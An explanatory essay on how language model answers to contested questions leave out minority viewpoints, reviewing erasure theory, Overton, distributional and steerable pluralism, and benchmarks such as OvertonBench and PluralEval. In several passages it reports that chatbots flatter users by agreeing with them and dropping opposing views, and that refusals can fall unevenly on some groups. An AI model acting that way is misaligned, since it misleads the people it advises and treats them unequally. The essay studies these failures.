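# Under-representation of minority views in language model outputs as a fairness harm

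## How language models answer contested questions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as the AI summaries at the top of search results. People ask these systems questions about religion, migration, illness, identity and politics, and informed people disagree on many of those questions. A viewpoint is under-represented when the answers give it less space than a stated standard requires. The viewpoint may be one that few people hold, or one characteristic of a socially marginalised group. An answer can be polite and accurate and still leave it out.

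Take a family whose father is dying. He can no longer speak, a tube supplies his food and water, and the doctors have asked whether to continue. His daughter asks a chatbot how the family should decide. Here are two possible answers, both invented for illustration. The first:

> I'm so sorry. Anything your father told you or wrote down about the care he wanted is a good place to start. His doctors can tell you what the tube can still do for him and what discomfort it may cause. Some families put comfort first. Others, including some Catholic, Orthodox Jewish and Muslim families, believe that life belongs to God and that they owe a dying person food and water for as long as his body can use them. If that is your family's tradition, you may want to talk to your priest, rabbi or imam before you answer the doctors.

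And the second:

> I'm so sorry. A good place to start is anything your father told you, or wrote down, about the care he wanted. His doctors can explain what the tube can still do for him and what discomfort it may cause. Some families put comfort first, and others want as much time together as they can have. A palliative care nurse or the hospital's ethics committee can help you talk it through.

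Both answers are kind, contain no false statements, and allow for a family that decides to keep the tube. But the second gives only one reason for keeping it, more time together, so a family motivated by religious duty will not find its reason there.

### From training text to an answer

In the first stage of training, a language model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) puts the amount of training text at hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens. Most of it comes from the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who wrote this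 text often don't know it is used for training.

A model fresh from this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons between answers, which is called preference training. Usually, paid annotators rank several answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more probable. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should prioritize.

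A model can also stand in for the annotators. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic had its model Claude write two responses to each of a set of made-up scenarios. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the model kept to the company's "constitution", a document that sets out the behaviour Anthropic wants. Grades from either people or models affect which reasons appear in later answers.

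The finished model still produces an answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "Your family might begin with" the model gives the word "faith" a probability of 3 per cent. About three in a hundred answers would then begin with faith, and the daughter, who asks once, would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing one of the others. Each draw also changes what is likely to follow, so an answer that begins with faith may be more likely to mention the priest or the imam than one that begins with comfort. Developers can instead set the software to always take the most probable token, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, and in this example none of them would begin with faith.

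Answers vary partly by chance and partly with what the asker reveals. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in conversations where people wanted personal guidance. The classifier flagged 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A sycophantic model would probably bring up religious duty with a daughter who had already mentioned it, and agree with her. This does little for an undecided sister who says nothing about religion.

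### Factual and contested questions

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because they hold different values, because their interests conflict, or because the evidence is inconclusive. How many refugees a country should admit is contested for all three reasons. Whether a family should stop a father's feeding tube is contested because people hold different values, and sometimes also because doctors cannot tell how much he still feels. Evidence can settle some of the family's other questions, such as what the tube does and whether local law allows a daughter to refuse treatment on her father's behalf. A chatbot's answers to those questions are either right or wrong.

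Real questions usually mix factual and contested elements, and people sometimes dispute which are which. The distinction still matters because an answer to a factual question can be right to omit a minority position. A reply about whether vaccines cause autism does not become fairer by giving equal room to people who believe they do. Accuracy gives a developer much less guidance on which reasons to include in an answer to a contested question, since every statement in both invented answers could be true.

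### What makes a context sensitive

*Bias Ahead* (Voria, De Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines a sensitive prompt as an input that does not itself discriminate but is likely to draw a biased or harmful output because of its topic, such as mental health, immigration, disability, religion or social identity. The researchers collected 12,801 prompts, most from real conversations and some generated with ChatGPT, and labelled 2,710 of them sensitive. They sorted the sensitive prompts into seven categories: religion and philosophy, politics and society, relationships, health, identity and diversity, sexual content, and security.

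That definition is broad enough to include requests for pornography and questions about crime. A narrower one suits the problem of missing views better. A sensitive social context is a setting, such as religion, migration, health, disability or identity, where a statement about a group affects the group's standing or treatment. Some sensitive questions are not contested. "Can I die when I stop eating meat?", one of the prompts in the collection, may come from a frightened person, but doctors can answer it. The dying father's case is both sensitive and contested, as are many questions about immigration or gender.

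Voria and colleagues then ran 500 of the sensitive prompts three times each on three small open models and judged all 4,500 answers by hand. The models did comparatively well on religion and politics. They did worse on relationships, health and identity, where the answers were often factually correct but ignored the asker's situation. Even when a prompt described a possibly serious medical condition, none of the models suggested seeing a professional.

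Meta's Llama model answered each of the 73 prompts about politics and society three times. It gave three adequate answers to 51 prompts and none to 10. For the remaining 12, whether a person got an adequate answer depended on which of the three answers they received.

In this study, an adequate answer was one that was accurate, clear and respectful of the context. The annotators also looked for hidden ideological stances in ethically complex cases, but they did not tally the viewpoints in each answer, so the second invented answer would very likely have passed. Answers on religion and politics could therefore have earned good marks while leaving out many views. The researchers' 160-word limit may even have encouraged omission, since it left little room for a range of views and the reasons behind them. The models were also far smaller than those behind the popular chatbots, and Voria and colleagues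 caution that larger ones may behave differently. They list omission, along with tone and framing, as a form of unfairness that standard fairness metrics miss.

### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people conducted in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen per cent get news from chatbots, and one in ten get emotional support from them, rising to one in five among adults under 30. People also read text written by models without opening a chatbot, since six in ten say they read the AI summaries that search engines show.

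People often ask chatbots about health. In June 2026, 34 per cent of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Eighteen per cent of adults said they use them to get information they feel uncomfortable talking about. These people may not discuss the subject with anyone who could supply what the chatbot left out. Use is higher among Asian (56 per cent, English speakers only), Hispanic (39 per cent) and Black adults (35 per cent) than among white adults (29 per cent).

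Religion comes up less often, but not rarely. Barna, a US firm that studies faith and culture, surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025 with the technology company Gloo. About a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month. Barna reported in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) that one in three US adults considered AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet 83 per cent of practising Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture.

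In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, 23 per cent said they use chatbots to learn more about a current issue, and about 56 per cent said they never use them to learn about politics.

These figures are all American, and they group use by topic. Questions about the dose of a painkiller and about whether to stop treatment both count as health, so the surveys cannot show how many people ask contested questions.

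Records of actual conversations come closer. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6 per cent sought personal guidance, meaning advice on what the user should do. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of these and relationships 12 per cent. Some of the more serious requests concerned immigration, and some people said they came to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. The count excludes requests for facts or general opinions. It would include the daughter's question but probably not "Is it wrong to let a dying person go without food?", which is just as contested, so 6 per cent understates how often Claude gets questions of this kind.

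### Representation and allocation

Early research on fairness in automated systems mostly studied decisions, such as a bank's software turning down a loan or a hiring tool rejecting an application. An auditor can compare the results of these decisions for men and women, or for Black and white applicants. A language model answering a question about a dying father makes no such decision, so explaining what could be unfair about its answer requires a different idea of harm.

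In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocative harms from representational harms. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) summarises allocative harms as those that occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups, and representational harms as those that concern how a system depicts people. Also in 2017, Crawford brought the idea to a wide audience in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at a large machine-learning conference that Gizmodo covered.

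Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, applied the distinction to language technology in a survey of 146 papers on "bias". They count three things as representational harm: showing some social groups less favourably than others, demeaning them, and failing to recognise that they exist. They criticise many papers on stereotypes for justifying the work by pointing to jobs that people might later lose, without measuring any such loss. Only four of the 146 papers proposed a way to measure or reduce harms of allocation. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms do not need this justification, because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place, which is harmful even if nobody loses a job.

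Gallegos and colleagues note that representational harms can lead to allocational ones. They list erasure as a representational harm and define it as the omission or invisibility of a social group's language and experiences.

If the second invented answer harms anyone, erasure is the obvious heading, but it fits loosely because these definitions concern social groups and the answer leaves out a reason. Many Catholics would stop using the tube, and some people with no religion would keep using it. An answer could mention Catholics and still omit what devout Catholics think, or it could explain the religious reason fairly without naming any group.

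The case leaves three questions. First, what do the models' answers leave out, and how can anyone tell when each answer is only one of many the model could have given? Second, does the omission wrong anyone if every sentence is true and courteous? Third, if it does, what standard could a developer use to correct it, given that no answer can include everything everyone believes?

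## What counts as a minority view, and as leaving it out

People use "minority view" in at least four ways. It can mean a view that few people in a given population hold, a view characteristic of a socially marginalised group of any size, or a dissenting view within such a group. It can also mean a view that its holder feels is unusual, though the holder may be wrong about what other people think. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that the people who felt this way and the people whose reasoning was statistically rare overlapped by less than 10 per cent.

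Often several of these are true at once. They come apart in some quite ordinary cases.

### Four hard cases

Jehovah's Witnesses teach that God forbids blood transfusions. Few people in any country agree, but this is the standard view among Witnesses, so it is a minority view only relative to some larger population. Whether Witnesses are also a marginalised group depends on the country. Russia banned the organisation in 2017, while its members worship freely in the United States.

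A viewpoint is a position together with the reasons its holders would recognise as theirs, so a viewpoint can be rare even when the position is common. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who would accept a blood transfusion disagrees with his congregation but agrees with nearly everyone else. If he would accept it because of his own reading of scripture, though, very few people share his reasons.

A gay man who opposes same-sex marriage shares his position with a sizeable minority of Americans, but he is unusual among gay people. An answer about "what gay people think" will probably leave him out. So will an answer that presents opposition to same-sex marriage as a view only straight people hold.

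In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked models to write as people with unexpected combinations of traits, such as political liberals who want more military spending. The models were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards these people than towards more typical ones, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead of the requested one.

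Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, gave three small open models background descriptions drawn from real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. On political questions, all three models got 13.8 per cent right. The identical scores suggest that the models were giving much the same answers whichever person they were given. After extra training that tied each background to the person's actual answers, two of the models got nearly half right and the third about 31 per cent. These models are far weaker than the ones behind popular chatbots, and the scores cover typical respondents as well as unusual ones.

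Billionaires are a tiny group, but that does not make their opinions rare. Many people who are not rich agree with a billionaire who wants to abolish taxes on wealth. If he instead thinks people should pay a lower rate of tax the more they earn, few people share his view, so by a head count it is as much a minority view as the Witnesses' teaching on blood. But it is not the view of a marginalised group, and he can afford to publicise it. Whether it deserves a place in an answer as much as the Witnesses' teaching does is a separate question.

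Women are about half the population, so a view that is common among women cannot be rare, but it can still go unrecorded. In *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman noted that survey researchers had frequently neglected to ask women their opinions and concentrated on men's, and that researchers on voting had assumed women voted like their husbands. A test based only on numbers would not flag women's views as needing protection, but a test that looks for marginalised groups might. Someone using the second test could still mistake "women's views" for a single opinion, when they are only views more common among women than among men.

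### How a view goes missing

The second invented answer to the dying man's daughter contained nothing about religious duty. Complete absence of this kind is omission in the strict sense. A chatbot can also mention a view and still do badly by it. Here are four more invented replies:

- "Some religious families find it very hard to let go."
- "Some religions object to stopping tube feeding."
- Five paragraphs about comfort care, and then: "If you have religious concerns, the hospital chaplain can help."
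- "I can't discuss religion or end-of-life decisions. Please speak to a professional."

The reply about letting go replaces the family's reason, a duty they believe they have, with an outsider's guess that they are grieving. Something similar happened to the British diver Tom Daley in 2013, when he announced that he was seeing a man but still fancied girls, and most of the print media called him gay. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) use his case in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the field that builds language software) to show that adding something false can erase as effectively as deleting something true.

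Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested for this kind of replacement. In 2023 they asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups. One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. They also collected answers from real members of each group and from outsiders imitating that group. They compared the answers on six measures of similarity for each model. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the real members' answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, described its perspectives as "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me", whereas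 a blind person might well have talked about wages or border policy.

The effect was even stronger for white people, appearing in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the account that replaces a group's own does not always come from a dominant group. The harm may still be greater for groups that others have long spoken for. Wang and colleagues give the example of autistic people, whose wish for accommodation and less stigma has often lost out to requests from relatives and carers for medical treatment.

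The reply that some religions object to stopping tube feeding states the position accurately but gives no reason for it. The daughter therefore has nothing to weigh against comfort, and she may take the objection for an arbitrary rule. Reasons also differ between people discussing the same case for different purposes. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a clinician, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate who disagree about which concerns are relevant and what would justify a decision. A list of their conclusions would leave out most of these disagreements.

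The reply with the chaplain at the end has a problem of emphasis. One closing sentence may be all the space a rare view should get, or it may be far too little, and nobody can say which without a standard. Emphasis can also favour one explanation over another. Liu, Goel and colleagues cite a statement in which Airbnb said it was troubled by hosts who turned guests away because of "the color of their skin". A critic asked whether the real reason was that the hosts were racist. The company's wording draws attention to the guests' skin and away from the hosts' prejudice.

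A refusal leaves out every view, but refusals are not even-handed if they fall more on some people than on others. Developers have used blocklists, lists of words or topics that a system must avoid, to prevent hateful output, and these lists can also prevent people from talking about race. A chatbot that discusses feeding tubes until somebody mentions Islam treats families unequally, which it would not do if it never discussed feeding tubes with anyone.

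### From symbolic annihilation to erasure

Decades before anyone applied the idea to language models, the communication researcher George Gerbner wrote that representation in fiction "signifies social existence" and "absence means symbolic annihilation". People often trace the phrase "symbolic annihilation" to a 1976 article by Gerbner and Larry Gross, but Gaye Tuchman quotes it from Gerbner's 1972 work on television violence.

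Gaye Tuchman extended the term "symbolic annihilation" to cover condemnation and trivialisation as well as absence. Women made up 51 per cent of the US population and well over 40 per cent of the labour force, yet television showed about two men for every woman. In prime-time drama, men were 68 per cent of the characters in 1952 and 74 per cent in 1973. Women who did appear could still be trivialised. In the soap opera *The Doctors*, male physicians performed surgery, while female physicians mostly fetched case histories and filled in forms.

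These figures show who appeared and in what roles, but not which opinions the characters voiced. A drama with equal numbers of men and women could have all of them express the scriptwriter's politics. A count of characters also cannot establish how television affected its viewers. Looking back from this century, Gill remarks in *Gender* on the "extraordinary confidence" of the early analyses.

Research on language technology mostly uses the word "erasure" for omission. Liu, Goel and colleagues apply it to topics, histories and perspectives as well as to social groups. Their definition has six components, and an investigator has to specify each one.

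Their main example is an automatic summary of a news article about a police killing, which ends by saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The *target* is what the summary may erase, here the role of the police. The *object of analysis* is the text being examined, here the summary. The *base knowledge* is whatever that text ought to reflect. For a summary this is the original article, so leaving out a fact that the article never mentioned does not count as erasure. The *background conditions* are unjust or otherwise undesirable patterns that the text should not repeat, in this case the media's habit of playing down police violence. The *alternative* is a text that repeats the pattern less, such as "police officers shot and killed him". The *de-emphasis* is the difference between the two texts, which here is that the summary's wording hides who did the shooting.

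Most of these elements are easy to identify for the second invented answer. The target is the religious reason, the object of analysis is the answer, and the alternative is the first invented answer, which includes that reason. The de-emphasis consists of leaving that reason out. The base knowledge is broad, because people expect a general chatbot to know what Catholics, Jews and Muslims believe about dying.

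The background conditions are harder to show, because a critic would have to name a harmful pattern that the answer repeats. The critic might say that hospitals habitually treat religious duty as a private problem for the chaplain. Someone else could reply that most Americans are religious and that hospitals hear from them constantly. The critic would probably have a stronger case for Muslim families than for Catholic ones. If the critic cannot make the case, the answer omits a reason but erases nothing under this definition. A view that few people hold can therefore be under-represented without being erased.

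Liu, Goel and colleagues used the six components to examine nine earlier papers on erasure in language technology. Many of the papers look for erasure as a pattern across many outputs, although a single output can sometimes be enough, as with the police summary. The papers often refer to "power structures" or "hierarchies" without saying who has power over whom, and they rarely describe what a better output would be. Mollema (2025), who does struggle with this, objects to models giving a Western answer by default to questions like "What gives life to the body?", but it is not obvious what a model should say instead. Liu, Goel and colleagues urge researchers to attempt an answer anyway, since developers cannot aim for an output that nobody has described.

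### Three standards for how much space a view should get

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose three kinds of pluralism that a developer could use as standards for judging whether a view is under-represented.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term to questions and answers. An answer is *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for instance for safety. Let R be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a reasonable answer to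 the question x. The Overton window for x is then

W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R},

which is the set of all reasonable answers to x. A model M is Overton pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), so that it presents every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. It can do this in a single reply that brings them all together.

Under this definition, an answer can qualify through popularity alone, which helps large religions but does little for small ones. Few Americans share the Jehovah's Witnesses' scriptural belief that accepting blood transfusions is wrong. That belief would probably fall outside the window if the whole country were polled, but it would fall inside if only Witnesses were. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* raises the same difficulty by asking what counts as reasonable, "and for whom?"

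The definition also gives no number for a "significant swath". Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar responses, and then polling again to see which responses have some minimum level of support, though somebody still has to choose that minimum. They also warn of false balance, where a model gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one, and suggest that answers could state how much support each view has. There is also a dispute over whether a chatbot may leave out views that really are unreasonable.

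Distributional pluralism concerns many answers to the same question. A model meets this standard if it is as likely to give any particular answer as the members of a chosen population are:

P(model M answers y to x) = share of population G that answers y to x.

Sorensen and colleagues intend proportionality for uses such as testing a survey on a model before paying human respondents. They note that a model that matches a population's views will also produce harmful opinions as often as people in that population express them.

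Steerable pluralism applies when somebody asks for an answer from a particular perspective. The model should faithfully reflect the requested attribute, such as a religion, a political school or a value. Developers have to decide which attributes to allow. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models that speak for a demographic group often miss the range of opinion within it. A model that can only write as "a gay man" would poorly represent the gay man who opposes same-sex marriage.

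The Overton standard calls for variety within one response, while the distributional standard calls for variety across repeated responses. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes these two kinds of variety and reports that current models tend to combine several perspectives in one answer and then give much the same answer each time.

### A hundred people and three chatbots

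Suppose the father left no instructions, and 100 people consider his case. Seventy say the family should stop tube feeding and keep him comfortable. Twenty say the family should continue it for a few weeks and then decide, because doctors can be wrong about how long a patient has to live. Ten say the family should continue it for as long as his body can use the food, because his life belongs to God. Suppose also that all three views count as reasonable, and that three invented chatbots then get the same question.

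| | Asked 100 times what the family should do | Asked to explain the religious case for continuing | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | Explains all three views every time | Explains all three views again | Overton |
| Chatbot B | Says "stop" 70 times, "wait" 20 times and "continue" 10 times | Still picks one of the three at random, in the same proportions | Distributional |
| Chatbot C | Says "stop" 100 times | Explains the religious case well | Steerable |

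Chatbot A serves the undecided daughter best because she sees every view the first time she asks. But none of the 100 people gave a three-part answer, so a researcher using the chatbot to predict a survey would learn nothing about how common each view is. Chatbot A also frustrates a son who has made up his mind and wants help explaining his faith to his sister.

Chatbot B would please the survey researcher because its hundred answers, taken together, are in perfect proportion. But the daughter, who asks once, has a 90 per cent chance of not hearing the religious view. She would have to ask 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing it at least once. Each answer contains only one of the three views, so every one fails the Overton standard.

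Chatbot C helps the son but not his sister, because it explains the religious case only to people who know enough to ask for it.

One chatbot could meet all three standards, because they can apply to different requests. It could explain every view when someone wants advice, choose views in proportion to how common they are when asked to stand in for a member of the public, and argue one side when asked to. Conflicts arise when a developer optimises for one standard and assumes that the chatbot will then meet the others.

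The choice of score also matters, because a score can be the same whether or not a model leaves out a view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model that should give three answers in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 per cent but gives them in the proportions 70, 30 and 0. A common measure of the gap is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result. Here it is (0 + 10 + 10) / 2, or 10 percentage points, which seems small even though the model leaves out the view of one person in ten. A model that gave the answers in the proportions 60, 30 and 10 would have the same distance without leaving out any view.

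A chatbot may give each position in the right proportion and still leave out a minority view. Suppose Chatbot B says "continue" 10 times out of 100, but always because the family may want more time together. A researcher who counts only positions would find the minority fully represented, even though none of the ten people who wanted to continue would find their reason in any of its answers. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that matching how often people give an answer does not show that a model has captured why they give it.

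### Whose hundred people?

The example did not say where the 100 people came from. They could be a sample of US adults, of the chatbot's users, or of families with a relative in hospital, and opinion would probably divide differently in each. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat the choice of standard and the choice of reference population as separate layers. In the second, they distinguish an overall population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by something like age or religion.

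Suppose that 10 of the 100 people belong to one conservative congregation. Eight of these ten want to continue the tube indefinitely, as do two of the other 90 people. Continuing is then a minority view in the sample but a large majority view in the congregation. The other two members are dissenters within the congregation, though most of the sample agrees with them.

Now suppose a chatbot can tell from the conversation who belongs to the congregation. Each of the 100 people asks it once, and it says "continue" to ten people outside the congregation and nobody inside it. Its total of 10 out of 100 matches the sample as a whole, but every member of the congregation gets an answer that most of them reject. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar hypothetical to show that a perfect overall match can hide large errors in every subgroup.

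Checking each subgroup separately can leave few respondents in each. If a sample includes ten members of a congregation and two of them dissent, one person changing their mind moves the congregation's figure by ten percentage points, and a researcher studying the dissenters has only two people to go on. Surveys need many more respondents to measure the views of a small religion reliably, and more still to measure disagreement within it.

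Researchers do not always justify the population they choose. In 2023, Schwöbel and colleagues measured "geographic erasure" by comparing how likely models were to complete phrases like "I am from" with each country's name against that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu, Goel and colleagues ask why that should be the target rather than, for instance, the home countries of the model's users. Sorensen and colleagues leave open which population is right for a general chatbot. They add that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

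Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 papers that stated both a standard and a human reference population. Some papers tested more than one combination, for a total of 38: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. All four Overton tests used an overall population. None of the papers tested whether an answer covers the range of views within a particular group, such as what different Muslims think a family owes a dying father, although this combination may matter most for dissent within marginalised groups.

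## Measuring the views covered in a single answer

Coverage is the fraction of the distinct viewpoints on a question that an answer represents. To calculate it, a researcher needs a list of those viewpoints and a rule for deciding whether the answer represents each one. Researchers who write the list themselves will leave out views they have never heard of. If they also judge the answer, they may accept "Some religious families find it very hard to let go" as a fair account of a belief, though the people who hold that belief would not recognise it in that sentence.

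### Asking the people who hold the views

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) took both the list and the judgements from 1,208 members of the public in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The other 45 concern values and everyday life, such as "Should children look after parents in their old age?", and come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world put to chatbots.

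Each participant responded to three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view and voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants. They also read answers from eight models and rated each on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). This produced 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

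To list the views, software grouped participants who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis, an online system for mapping public opinion. Each group counted as one viewpoint. On average, participants agreed with 85 per cent of the statements they saw from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups. The groups therefore reflect real disagreement, though some overlap.

A view counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. Let W(x) be the set of views on question x. For a model M,

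coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that M's answer covers) / (number of views in W(x)).

The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, and the highest possible score is 1. This formula gives a view with one holder the same weight as a view with forty. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also calculate a weighted version. If p(y) is the share of participants who hold view y,

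weighted coverage(M, x) = the sum of p(y) over the views y that M's answer covers.

One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the participants formed six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six views. About 61 per cent of participants believed that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5 per cent accepted regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. The model's coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on both measures. Even the 61 per cent who wanted stricter laws did not, on average, feel that those models' answers mostly represented them.

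### Majorities go missing too

The eight models had an average OvertonScore of 0.39 across all 60 questions, after adjusting for question difficulty. Scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The weighted average was 0.48. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight answers covered it, the score was 0.687, so someone who consulted all eight models would still miss almost a third of the views.

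Seven of the eight models must sometimes have missed even the largest group's view, so these numbers don't prove that models leave out minorities in particular. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and satisfying other groups as well could only raise it. The seven models scored below 0.524, while DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530. Larger groups tended to give the answers higher ratings, but the correlation was weak, at 0.25.

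On two of the political questions, the share of views that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered differed widely from the share of participants who held them. On gay conversion therapy, it covered only two of 13 views, but 82 per cent of participants held one of those two. Each of the 11 views it missed had only one holder in the sample. On whether Russia is an ally, it covered four of eight views, but each of those four had only one holder, and the other 93 per cent of participants held views it missed.

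These groups of one are a weakness of the unweighted score. A view held by one participant counts as covered if that person rates the answer 4, whereas a group of 40 has to average 4, and people who share a position may still disagree about whether an answer represents it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain the poor results for majority views. One person's rating is also weak evidence of how well answers usually represent a rare view. OvertonBench shows that many people felt unrepresented by the answers, but it cannot show whether people with rare views fared worse than everyone else.

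No model did best on both sets of questions. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest score and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini had the lowest weighted score.

### Neutral answers can be narrow

Developers often try to reduce slant, a tendency to favour one political side, as judged by readers. An answer may avoid slant by presenting both sides fairly or by being too general to favour either, but only an answer that presents both sides would have good coverage.

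Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's Model Slant scores for the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both studies. Models whose slant scores were closer to neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of -0.41. The clearest case was o4-mini, which had the highest coverage on these questions and was the second most slanted model in the Model Slant ranking.

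Seven models is a very small sample, though. If slant and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The comparison gives developers a reason to measure the two separately, but it does not establish that improving one must worsen the other.

### When the user takes a side

The OvertonBench questions gave models no information about the person asking, but real users often reveal what they think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer when users do this.

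The PluralEval method takes its list of views from about 1,200 threads in three Reddit communities, one about economics, one about politics and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. Software splits each comment into single opinions, groups similar opinions and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A language model then checks which of these a chatbot's answers express. This is much cheaper than recruiting 1,208 people, but the list cannot include a view that nobody posted, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male.

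Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, and the views that disappeared were mainly those opposed to it. The models also became worse at judging which views were popular. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from a personal-dispute thread. It was right 77.4 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 per cent when the prompt included a belief.

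So a score from neutral prompts may overstate how well a chatbot covers opposing views when users state their own. If the dying man's daughter says she wants to stop the feeding tube, a chatbot that behaves this way becomes less likely to tell her why other families would continue. Her brother, who wants to continue for religious reasons, would hear less about comfort as a reason to stop.

PluralEval's own coverage figures are also generous, because Mundada and colleagues count views across several answers to the same prompt. One of the paper's reviewers objected that a user normally sees only one answer.

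### Religion in everyday advice

Between 75 and 80 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religion, so religious people are not a numerical minority, but chatbots may still leave religion out of their advice. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of this by a group of universities with religious affiliations.

One study put 150 questions to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT and concerned personal or ethical matters, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" None asked about religion directly. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each answer mentioned a religion, a religious practice such as prayer or meditation, or a religious leader. A single mention earned full marks. The average score was 0.084, so about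 one answer in twelve contained such a mention.

Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 US adults to decide whether that is too few. Each person read ten questions and rated how much they would expect an answer to refer to religion if two ordinary people were discussing the question. The typical rating was about 3 out of 5 ("maybe"). More religious people gave higher ratings, but even non-religious people gave moderate ones.

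This is a sensible way to find a standard, but "maybe" does not specify how many answers should mention religion. The choice of questions also exaggerates the gap. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which the survey and the models differed most. The one-in-twelve figure therefore applies only to those questions, and the rate for everyday advice in general is probably higher.

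The paper also concludes that models bring up religion for abstract questions about death or meaning but neglect it in practical situations such as grief. Its results do not clearly support this, because one passage lists grief among the topics where models mentioned religion most and another lists it among those where they mentioned it least.

Requiring only that an answer mention a view is a very low standard. "Some religious families find it very hard to let go" would get full marks, and so would a suggestion to try meditation. A chatbot could score 1 on every question without explaining why a Muslim family might want to keep a feeding tube in place.

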